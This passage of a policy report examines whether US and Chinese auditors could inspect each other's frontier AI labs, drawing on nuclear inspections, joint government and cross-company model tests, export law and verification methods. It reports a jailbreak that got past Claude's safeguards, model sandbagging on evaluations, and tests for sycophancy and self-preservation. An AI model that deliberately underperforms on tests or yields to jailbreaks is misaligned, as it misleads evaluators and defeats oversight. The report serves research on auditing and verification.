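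It is less clear how much the IAEA contributed as the third party. In the Resende dispute it was itself one of the parties, and ABACC had already accepted Brazil's terms. Its main value may be to make the inspections credible to countries outside the region, which might otherwise suspect two neighbours of covering for each other. Rivals can sometimes inspect each other without a third party, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at missile sites under a 1987 treaty.

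Theft of secrets seems to have been a worry in both systems. Brazil could put its secret behind a panel because the inspectors didn't need to see it. In Korea, the inspectors had to verify how many troops and weapons were arriving, which was also what an enemy would most like to know, so it couldn't be hidden from them. Frontier AI companies have some secrets that auditors don't need to see and others that auditors would have to check.

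Two cases aren't enough to tell which of these differences decided the outcome, because nearly all of them would have pushed it in the same direction. The settlement, the crossed teams, the IAEA and the panels each explain the record equally well. Separating their effects would take cases that combine these features differently, such as mixed teams from countries that had already settled their quarrel.

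An inspection agency's survival is also a poor measure of the quality of its audits. ABACC has lasted for 35 years, but neither country appears to have diverted uranium in that time, so nobody knows whether its inspectors would have caught a diversion.

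## Joint tests of AI models by allied governments and by rival companies

Two organisations can test the same AI model more easily than two inspectors can visit the same nuclear plant, because each can question the model from its own office and then compare scores. Allied governments have run such tests since 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025. The testers examined only the models, not the companies' security, decisions or internal use of AI, so none of these tests was a full audit. None appears to have paired American and Chinese state evaluators. But these cases come closest to the work a pair of AI auditors would do, and the governments published detailed accounts of where their results differed.

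### Britain and America test Claude and o1

In the autumn of 2024, the American and British AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortly before its release. They tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way that December. The American institute is now called CAISI, and the British one the AI Security Institute. Both models are long out of date, so this section uses their scores only as evidence about joint testing.

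The institutes called the tests joint, but each ran its own and reported its own results, without combining scores. In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) write that they helped each other with methods and interpretation, and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. They also warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe to release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes a more accurate description, "separate but complementary tests". The arrangement is closest to a dual audit, although their tests overlapped considerably and neither institute gave an overall opinion.

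Both institutes tested Claude's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. The British institute did not publish its biology results, so the public saw only the American ones.

To test hacking skills, both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. The American institute used 40 public challenges from a benchmark called Cybench. The British institute used 47, 32 of them private. The table shows the share of challenges each model solved at least once in ten attempts.

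| Model and test | New model | Best comparison model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, British test, non-expert level | 90% | 82% |
| Claude, British test, apprentice level | 36% | 29% |
| Claude, American test | 32.5% | 35% |
| o1, British test, non-expert level | 79% | 90% |
| o1, British test, apprentice level | 46% | 46% |
| o1, American test | 45% | 35% |

The institutes' results conflicted both times. Claude came first only on the British challenges, and o1 only on the American ones. A government that saw only one set of results could easily have been too confident about whether the new model was better at hacking than existing ones.

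Some of these gaps are tiny. Claude trailed by one challenge out of 40 on the American test and led by one out of 14 at the British apprentice level. The institutes also compared Claude with different models, and only the American comparison included OpenAI's o1-preview. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that the early version of o1 they tested had trouble using software tools, and that they adapted their own software to help it recover from errors. It may have recovered better in one institute's tests than in the other's.

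Access was still limited with two testers. Both institutes had only a short time with each model, and they acknowledge that longer testing would have supported firmer conclusions. The version of o1 they received also lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned to add before release.

The institutes cooperated most closely on testing Claude's safeguards. The British institute gave the Americans a private "jailbreak" it had developed against an older Claude. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Both institutes tried it on the new model with the same three categories of harmful request. The British institute counted how often Claude complied, and found that it did so on 78 percent of first attempts. The American institute graded how helpful the answers were from 1 to 5, and gave at least half of them 4 or more. Both concluded that people could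 get around the safeguards. Because the institutes graded the answers differently, their agreement is better evidence than two identical scores from the same grader would have been.

Rival governments would find this kind of cooperation much harder, because a working jailbreak is useful to an attacker. In the o1 test, experts from the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, also read transcripts of the models' hacking attempts. If China were the partner, its security services would presumably want to read them too.

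### A six-point gap in school maths

In November 2024 the two institutes joined others in an international network. China is not one of the network's ten members, which UK AISI (2026) lists as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Just before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights the company had published. They wanted to compare methods, so they chose easy public tests. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that, on the same set of maths word problems for schoolchildren, the American institute scored the model at 96.4 percent, the British at 94.8 and the Singaporean at 89.9.

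The three teams met weekly, exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to extract the final number from each answer. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

The institutes also gave the model a reading test that included unanswerable questions, to see whether it would invent answers. This time they chose to word their instructions differently. The American institute told the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining its instructions. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's.

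Nobody had made a mistake on the reading test, but a regulator with a threshold of 80 would have received one score above it and two below. Which score is right depends on the purpose of the test. To find out what a determined criminal could get a model to do, the tester should try hard to bring out its best performance. Simple instructions may be more realistic if the concern is how the model treats an ordinary user. Two auditors need to agree on the purpose before they start, and the network suggested that testers register their methods in advance.

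Even these friendly governments, using questions with known answers, needed to share code and transcripts to explain a six-point gap. An American and a Chinese auditor who found the same gap on a test of biological weapons knowledge might not be allowed to exchange transcripts. Each could then suspect the other of bad faith, even if the real cause was a limit on answer length.

### Tests in many languages

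In the network's second exercise, in 2025, nine members tested whether models' safeguards worked in ten languages. The United States did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts and checked the answers of two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

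Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and to avoid duplicating all the work, Japan and Australia repeated only the Japanese and Mandarin ones on their own systems. Checking a partner's results this way takes little work, but it can miss many faults. A fault in Singapore's computers that affected every language would probably have shown up in either repeat. A fault in a single language had only a one in five chance of affecting one of the two repeated, and a badly designed question would have misled all three countries.

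In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the same nine members tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when tasks involved fraud or could leak sensitive information, one of the two models tested behaved safely in 46 percent of them on average and the other in 23 percent.

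Native speakers helped explain some odd results. One model scored 8 percentage points safer in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. Canada's testers found that models often failed to complete harmful tasks in Farsi because they couldn't use the tools properly, not because they recognised the danger. The testers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

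These tests support the claim that a second auditor with different skills can find more problems. But they don't show that the auditor has to come from a rival country. Canada tested in Farsi without help from Iran, and Australia and Singapore tested in Mandarin without help from China. An American auditor could also hire people who speak Chinese.

### Disagreements over what counts as safe

The third exercise also used two other AI models as judges and compared their verdicts with those of human reviewers. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For example, they sometimes passed an agent that had started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question, while the humans failed it for having started.

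The human reviewers also disagreed with each other. Seah and colleagues give two examples: whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, and whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without removing the patient's name. Members dealt with such cases by discussing them and refining their definitions. American and Chinese officials could easily disagree about blocked websites for political reasons, and more discussion might not help. A pair of auditors could leave out such questions and still agree on others, such as whether a model helps people make weapons.

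In the hacking part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. Each of the three testers changed different settings, such as how much text a model could produce or which tools it could use. This let them cover more settings than identical tests would have.

Some of the challenges were faulty. The instructions for one challenge gave the name of a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts by one of the agents failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40 percent of one model's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's. Running the same challenges in a second country would have reproduced the wrong file name. The testers found the mistake by reading transcripts, a task that two auditors might each leave to the other.

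A partner did improve the method in one case. The AI judges' instructions included working out what kind of risk each task involved, which the testers already knew. France noticed that this step was unnecessary and tried a simpler version. The improvement was small, but France had studied the method closely enough to criticise it.

### From safety institutes to measurement science

In December 2025 the network met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK government announced that Britain would coordinate it. The United States hosted the meeting and is still a member. Two months later NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, said the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

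The members have kept working together, mostly on methods. In January 2026 South Korea and Singapore finished a joint test of whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office and customer-service tasks, described in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). In July the network published a best-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Common methods would prevent accidental disagreements like the one over school maths, but they would not give the institutes access to new models. In 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, which two years earlier had tested Claude before release.

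### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic are commercial rivals, so each has a reason to look hard for faults in the other's models. In the summer of 2025 they tested each other's models, hoping to find problems their own tests had missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI called it the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing", quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*.

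OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already public, and each used its own tests. Anthropic examined whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, reported wrongdoing or helped people do harm, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Both companies published their findings on the same day in August. Neither needed the other's signature, so a disagreement could not have stopped either from publishing.

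*OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing* reports that the two companies' models differed sharply in how often they made things up and how often they refused to answer. Both companies also found cases of sycophancy, in which a model went along with a user's harmful behaviour.

Refusals show why it matters who writes the test. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 70 right, while another refuses 60 and gets 32 of the other 40 right. The second makes 8 false statements instead of 30, but gives fewer than half as many correct answers. A company's preference between them will depend on whether it worries more about false statements or unhelpful answers. Each company would probably write a test that suited its own model, even without meaning to. Publishing both sets of results at least lets readers compare the two views.

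By the time the results came out, Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, according to SQ Magazine. The companies published anyway, so rivals can finish a joint project despite a dispute when they risk little. But each company was publishing results about the other, so both also had a reason to be polite. We can't tell from the exercise which motive was stronger, because nobody knew how many faults there were to find.

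### The deal that reached the lawyers

In early 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed testing each other's models again, this time under a legally binding agreement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. Each company would test the other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and dangers through an API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model. The terms excluded unreleased models, and each side promised not to keep the other's data.

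This was less access than the British and American institutes had in 2024, since they tested models before release, and far less than METR now has at Anthropic. The tests would also have come too late to catch problems while the companies were using new models internally.

The promise not to keep data could also have weakened the tests if the draft counted a model's answers as data, because an auditor who has to delete the answers can't show them to anyone who doubts the findings. A third party could perhaps store the transcripts so that neither company had to trust the other with them.

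The companies never completed the deal, and the reasons aren't public. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, a column for investors, Ehsan (2026) suggests three possible obstacles. The tester would learn where a rival's model was weak. It could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. And a written warning from a rival could be used in court against a company that released its model anyway. Elon Musk has argued that a company's liability in that situation "would be enormous".

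None of this explains why the companies tested each other in 2025 but not in 2026, since they faced much the same risks in both years. Any paying customer can also see some of a commercial model's weaknesses. Liability is perhaps the most plausible of the three, because lawyers negotiating a binding contract would be more likely to raise it than researchers planning an informal exercise. But this is guesswork, and the companies may have had other priorities.

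If liability was the obstacle, it would affect any voluntary pairing of auditors. A company has reason to fix a real danger that a second auditor finds, but it may be reluctant to invite that auditor because the findings could leave a damaging written record. Ehsan argues that a rule for all companies would remove the disadvantage of going first. He also warns that two dominant companies could certify each other and shut out smaller competitors without making anyone much safer.

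### Talks on a standards body

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also discussed creating a standards body for the AI industry. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that his company had been working with the other two on safety for several weeks. He said OpenAI did not need an exemption from competition law to do so, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

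Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption anyway. It would let AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. In September, it looked unlikely to pass before the end of the year.

A standards body could settle in advance many of the questions that divided the institutes, such as how long a model's answers may be and what counts as a refusal. Auditors using the same standards would have fewer accidental disagreements, but they would also share any gaps in those standards. Companies that write their own standards may leave out whatever is most awkward for them. The risk of shared gaps is another reason to standardise only some of the tests.

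The American companies' cooperation is partly directed against China. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors trying to copy their models through distillation, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). A Chinese auditor who sent an American model thousands of questions and saved the answers would look much like one of those competitors.

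## What a foreign auditor could be allowed to see

Suppose a Chinese auditor inspects an American laboratory and an American auditor inspects a Chinese one. The evidence each auditor needs could also be useful to the government that sent them.

| Evidence | What it would prove | What China could gain at a US lab | What the US could gain at a Chinese lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model behaviour | Whether the model does dangerous things when tested | Working jailbreaks, and answers for training an imitation | Little if the model is public; otherwise, how close China is |
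| Weights | Which model the company runs, and how easily its safeguards come off | The entire model | Nothing if the weights are public; otherwise, the entire model |
| Training records | How much computing power and what data the company used | Methods for training better models | Which chips the company has, and whether it copied American models |
| Security arrangements | Whether someone could steal or alter a model | A way in | A way in |
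| Staff interviews | Whether staff follow the written policies | Know-how, and names of people to recruit or threaten | The same, plus links to the military |
| Incident logs | What went wrong and how the company responded | Attacks that worked | Attacks that worked |

Weights are probably the most valuable item, but they are fairly easy to protect from a human visitor. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Printing that much data at 3,000 characters a page would take more than 300 million pages, so the main risk is a device that could copy the file. The auditor doesn't need a copy, because the company's own machines can run any tests that use the weights.

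A good training method may fit in one sentence, and an auditor will remember it even if the company keeps the auditor's notes. Industry-level technical metrics are less sensitive. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most or all frontier companies in both countries probably know these metrics already, so publishing them would be unlikely to change the balance. This argument is much weaker for one company's unpublished methods.

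Training records are sensitive for Chinese companies for a different reason. On 8 September 2026, three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. China called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Training records could help show whether a company had copied American models, and might also show whether it had obtained chips in breach of American export controls. A company that had done either would be giving evidence to a government that could punish it, so it might refuse an audit even if its models were safe.

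### Why security weaknesses are the hardest

For most evidence, an auditor can report the conclusion without the sensitive details. For example, they can report that a model helped with a weapon in 12 of 100 attempts without including the prompts. But if the auditor finds that contractors' accounts can access the model's weights, the finding itself is sensitive. The public needs to know because a thief could take the model and remove its safeguards, but an intelligence service could use the same information to steal the model.

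Vaguer wording helps only a little, because even a general statement that the company couldn't stop a state-backed thief would encourage one to try. The company can't screen off its defences, as Brazil could with its centrifuges at Resende, because the defences are what the auditor has come to check.

Withholding a report can also reveal the weakness. If an auditor publishes a clean report every spring and then publishes nothing one year, readers will guess that it found a weakness.

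Delaying publication is the best available compromise. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw and publish it later. Google's Project Zero normally gives the maker 90 days. An AI auditor could tell the company at once and give outsiders a cryptographic fingerprint of the written finding, a short code that reveals nothing about the text. Once the company had fixed the flaw, the auditor would publish the text, and anyone could check that it matched the fingerprint. The company could not deny that the auditor had written the finding months earlier, and foreign spies would learn about the flaw only after it was fixed.

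This works only if the auditor keeps the weaknesses secret until then, and some take much longer than 90 days to fix. A safer version would have the home auditor test the company's current security and the foreign auditor read the findings after the repairs. The foreign auditor could then see whether the company had fixed what the home auditor found, but would not know whether the home auditor had searched thoroughly enough.

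### Export controls, secrecy and spying laws

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and a conversation or a look at a screen can count as one. For example, a Chinese auditor in San Francisco would need a licence to see controlled technology for designing advanced chips.

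It is less clear how much of an AI company's other work the rules cover. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful unpublished models to the control list, but in May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Published information is exempt, but auditors mostly need unpublished information.

The regulations also cover technology for developing software that breaks into computers. They exempt reports of a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it, but a report to the Chinese government about a vulnerability in an American company's defences would probably not qualify.

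The deemed-export rule depends on the auditor's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, not on the employer. A Canadian who worked for a Shanghai institute would count as Canadian, but sending the technology on to Shanghai would be a separate export. Hiring auditors from third countries would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Chinese law creates similar problems for the American auditor. The state secrets law, as revised in 2024, also protects "work secrets", information that could do harm if leaked but doesn't qualify as a state secret. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to get official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies. This requirement might apply to an auditor with a regulator's powers but not to a private nonprofit. Officials can approve transfers when they want to, as they did with audit papers under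 the 2022 protocol.

Rules China issued in 2021 also restrict who can be told about software vulnerabilities. People who find an undisclosed flaw in China may not pass it to any foreign organisation except the product's maker, and the maker must report it to the industry ministry within two days. If an American auditor found such a flaw at a Chinese laboratory, the Chinese government could know about it within days, but the auditor could not legally tell the American government.

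The auditor's staff could also be in danger. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover any documents and data related to national security and interests, without defining those interests. That March, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees. Chinese engineers would probably hesitate to talk to an American auditor.

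Both governments would also worry that the visiting auditor might have to share what it learned with its own government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. It is hard to know how often the intelligence services use this law, but an American company could not safely assume that a Chinese auditor would be able to refuse.

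American law imposes no duty as general as China's, but American agencies can compel companies to provide data in many circumstances, and a government evaluator may voluntarily share its findings with those agencies. National Security Agency experts read transcripts from the joint test of OpenAI's o1, so a Chinese company would have good reason to expect them to read an American auditor's notes too.

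The two governments could license named auditors and exempt them from secrecy rules by treaty. They could also promise not to question their own auditors about what they saw, but neither could check that the other kept this promise. The safest approach is for auditors to learn as little as possible beyond what they need.

### Managed access, step by step

Managed access, a term from arms control, is an attempt to do this. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both China and the United States have joined, a country facing a surprise inspection may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. Inspectors may choose at random some of the buildings they enter. No country appears ever to have requested such an inspection, so these rules have had no real test.

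The first step is to turn a broad worry into a claim that someone can check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to do this and describes three ways to verify such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The paper has American, Chinese and European authors. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that works on international cooperation over AI safety, published it on 24 November.

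Suppose the claim is that an unreleased American model can complete no more than 20 of 100 hacking tasks written by a Chinese auditor. The test could work like this:

1. The company calculates a fingerprint of the model's weights and gives it to the auditor. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint, but the auditor can't reconstruct the weights from it.
2. The auditor gives the company a fingerprint of the tasks. The company can't train the model on tasks it hasn't seen, and the auditor can't replace them with harder ones later.
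3. The auditor enters a secure room without a phone or laptop. The company runs the tasks there on a computer with no outside connection, while the auditor watches.
4. The two sides check the score and release only a yes or no to the claim.

The auditor might be able to see the model's answers in the room but not take them away. This would prevent large-scale distillation, though the auditor could still remember a clever attack. The company would see the tasks once the test began and might learn what Chinese experts know about hacking. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among its best practices. Both sides could then inspect the testing equipment without the company seeing the questions.

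A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but a series of them can reveal a lot. Suppose the auditor asks whether a training run used more than a certain amount of computing power, and then keeps halving the remaining range. After ten answers, the range is about a thousandth of its original size. The two sides therefore need to agree on a short list of questions in advance and limit follow-ups.

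The company could support its claims about past events with a tamper-evident log, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. The company would regularly give the auditor the latest fingerprint but not the entries. If it later changed an old entry, the fingerprints would no longer match. The auditor could ask to see a random sample of entries, with names and technical details removed before the company makes its fingerprints. If the company had altered 5 percent of the entries in a long log, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

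An auditor can't use the log to find an incident that the company never recorded. Harack and colleagues describe an "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims. A company can show an auditor a training run that took place, but proving that there were no secret ones is much harder.

The hacking test also requires the auditor to trust that the computer loaded the model with the agreed fingerprint. A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for that trust. This is a cryptographic method for proving that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data used in it. The company could prove that a model with the agreed fingerprint gave a particular answer to a particular task, and the auditor could check the proof without seeing the weights.

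Even a perfect proof would not show that the score reflected the model's full ability. A model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. To rule this out, the auditor would need other evidence, such as whether the score jumps after the model is trained further on similar tasks.

### What works at frontier scale in 2026

Companies can already let outsiders examine frontier models through observed tests and secure rooms. METR has read confidential documents at Anthropic, and government institutes have tested models before release. These methods work technically, but none of the outsiders came from a rival country, so the methods have not had to withstand spying by a foreign intelligence service.

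Tamper-evident logs are also practical. Browsers such as Chrome already rely on public logs of this kind, which hold billions of entries, to check websites' security certificates. The hard part for an AI company would be agreeing on what staff must record and making sure they record it.

Zero-knowledge proofs are much further from practical use on the largest models. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang introduced zkLLM, which could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours. A method a hundred times faster would still need more than 11 minutes per run, and one hacking task may require hundreds of runs.

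Some AI chips offer a much faster alternative called confidential computing. They keep data encrypted while they work on it and issue a signed statement of what software they are running. But the auditor has to trust the chip's maker, and in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. The server's owner, usually the company being audited, may also be able to tamper with it. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract the keys used to sign such statements.

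Harack and colleagues propose hardware that both governments can inspect. Simple verification devices in data centres would record what the AI chips did, and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, would analyse the records without revealing them. The researchers judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They chose pessimistic assumptions, including that armies and intelligence agencies would use the AI systems concerned, which makes the forecast more credible. However, neither government appears to have started work on the scale they describe.

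Claims about chips may be easier to verify than claims about software. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit AI training. Governments would verify compliance partly by tracking AI chips. A foreign auditor could count chips without learning how a company trains its models. But the auditor would learn only what the company is able to train, not how safe its models are.

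China and the United States could also develop the verification tools together, since each government would be reluctant to trust a tool that the other had built alone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm, and finds that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Shih and colleagues discuss how to make such research trustworthy to both sides, and say that the methods need more testing before they can be used in practice.

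### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, the US and China held their first dialogue on AI under the current round of talks. It took place in New York as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

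After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, the US and China announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from the two sides, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls the Chinese statement light on details.

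A channel for reporting incidents raises some of the same questions as an audit, though it gives no one access to a laboratory. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says that the Chinese and US governments had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious enough to report, and that China did not want the United States to decide alone. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a Chinese state-media account, says the next meeting should define major risks, set deadlines for reporting incidents and decide what happens when a country fails to report one. Two auditors would need similar definitions to agree on what counts as a serious finding.

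The plans for November briefly came closer to auditing. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sharing methods would be a useful first step, since even allied institutes got different scores when they tested Llama.

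Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no exchange of testing methods and no progress on the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't say what they are. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military agreement will work.

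Officials may have exchanged testing methods privately, but there is no public sign of it. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Supporters, sceptics and a missing evaluator

Some American companies want more than the governments have agreed to. Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that countries should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump wrote the next day that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Amodei believes a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, so he would presumably want any verification to protect American secrets.

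In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic. If auditing worked this way, each country could examine its own companies and compare methods with the other. That would avoid most of the legal problems, but neither government could check the other's claims for itself.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' view that safety talks offer Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to refuse an American auditor, who would learn far more than a diplomat could.

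Chinese opinion is divided too. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an incident channel doesn't require strategic trust, because the two countries would only be acknowledging that both are vulnerable. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, describes signs that the two countries are beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety. Less friendly commentators quoted by Asia Times said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. The new chip restrictions in November fit the prediction about controls.

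Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that the incident channel will reduce competition and notes that private companies are not involved. The American proposal *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from IAPS, would include industry representatives alongside technical officials and cybersecurity experts. An audit would need companies' cooperation even more than an incident channel would, because they hold nearly all the evidence.

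If both governments agreed to exchange auditors, it is unclear whom China would send. The United States has CAISI, but China does not appear to have a government evaluator with a clear mandate to test frontier models for severe risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, is a network of research institutions that represents China abroad. The Cyberspace Administration reviews chatbots before their public release, but mainly for illegal or politically unwelcome content. Huxiu notes that China has not clearly said who would run its side of the incident channel either.

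China has researchers who could do the technical work. For example, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier AI risks in 2025. But an American company would need to know which ministry would receive the auditors' findings, and whether that ministry could stop the intelligence services from reading them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that disputes over access and verification could disrupt the talks themselves. American officials don't yet have an obvious counterpart to settle these disputes with, because China has no clear evaluator.

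## Pairing compared with other ways to improve an audit

Even if China had an evaluator to send, both governments would first have to consider whether they could get better audits more cheaply by changing how companies hire and pay a single auditor. The best evidence that such changes can improve audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Honest auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court order has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to have outside auditors measure their pollution every year. Plants originally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably skipped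 some of the measurements. The rules appeared strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly place about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees whatever the result. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

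The colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the colleges'.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

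The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to, puts the difference at 28 percent. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings.

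Accurate reports changed behaviour where plants had reason to expect a serious penalty. The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator rarely threatened to close plants slightly over the limit, but when a reading was over ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in more than 70 percent of cases.

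### Would the same reform work for AI?

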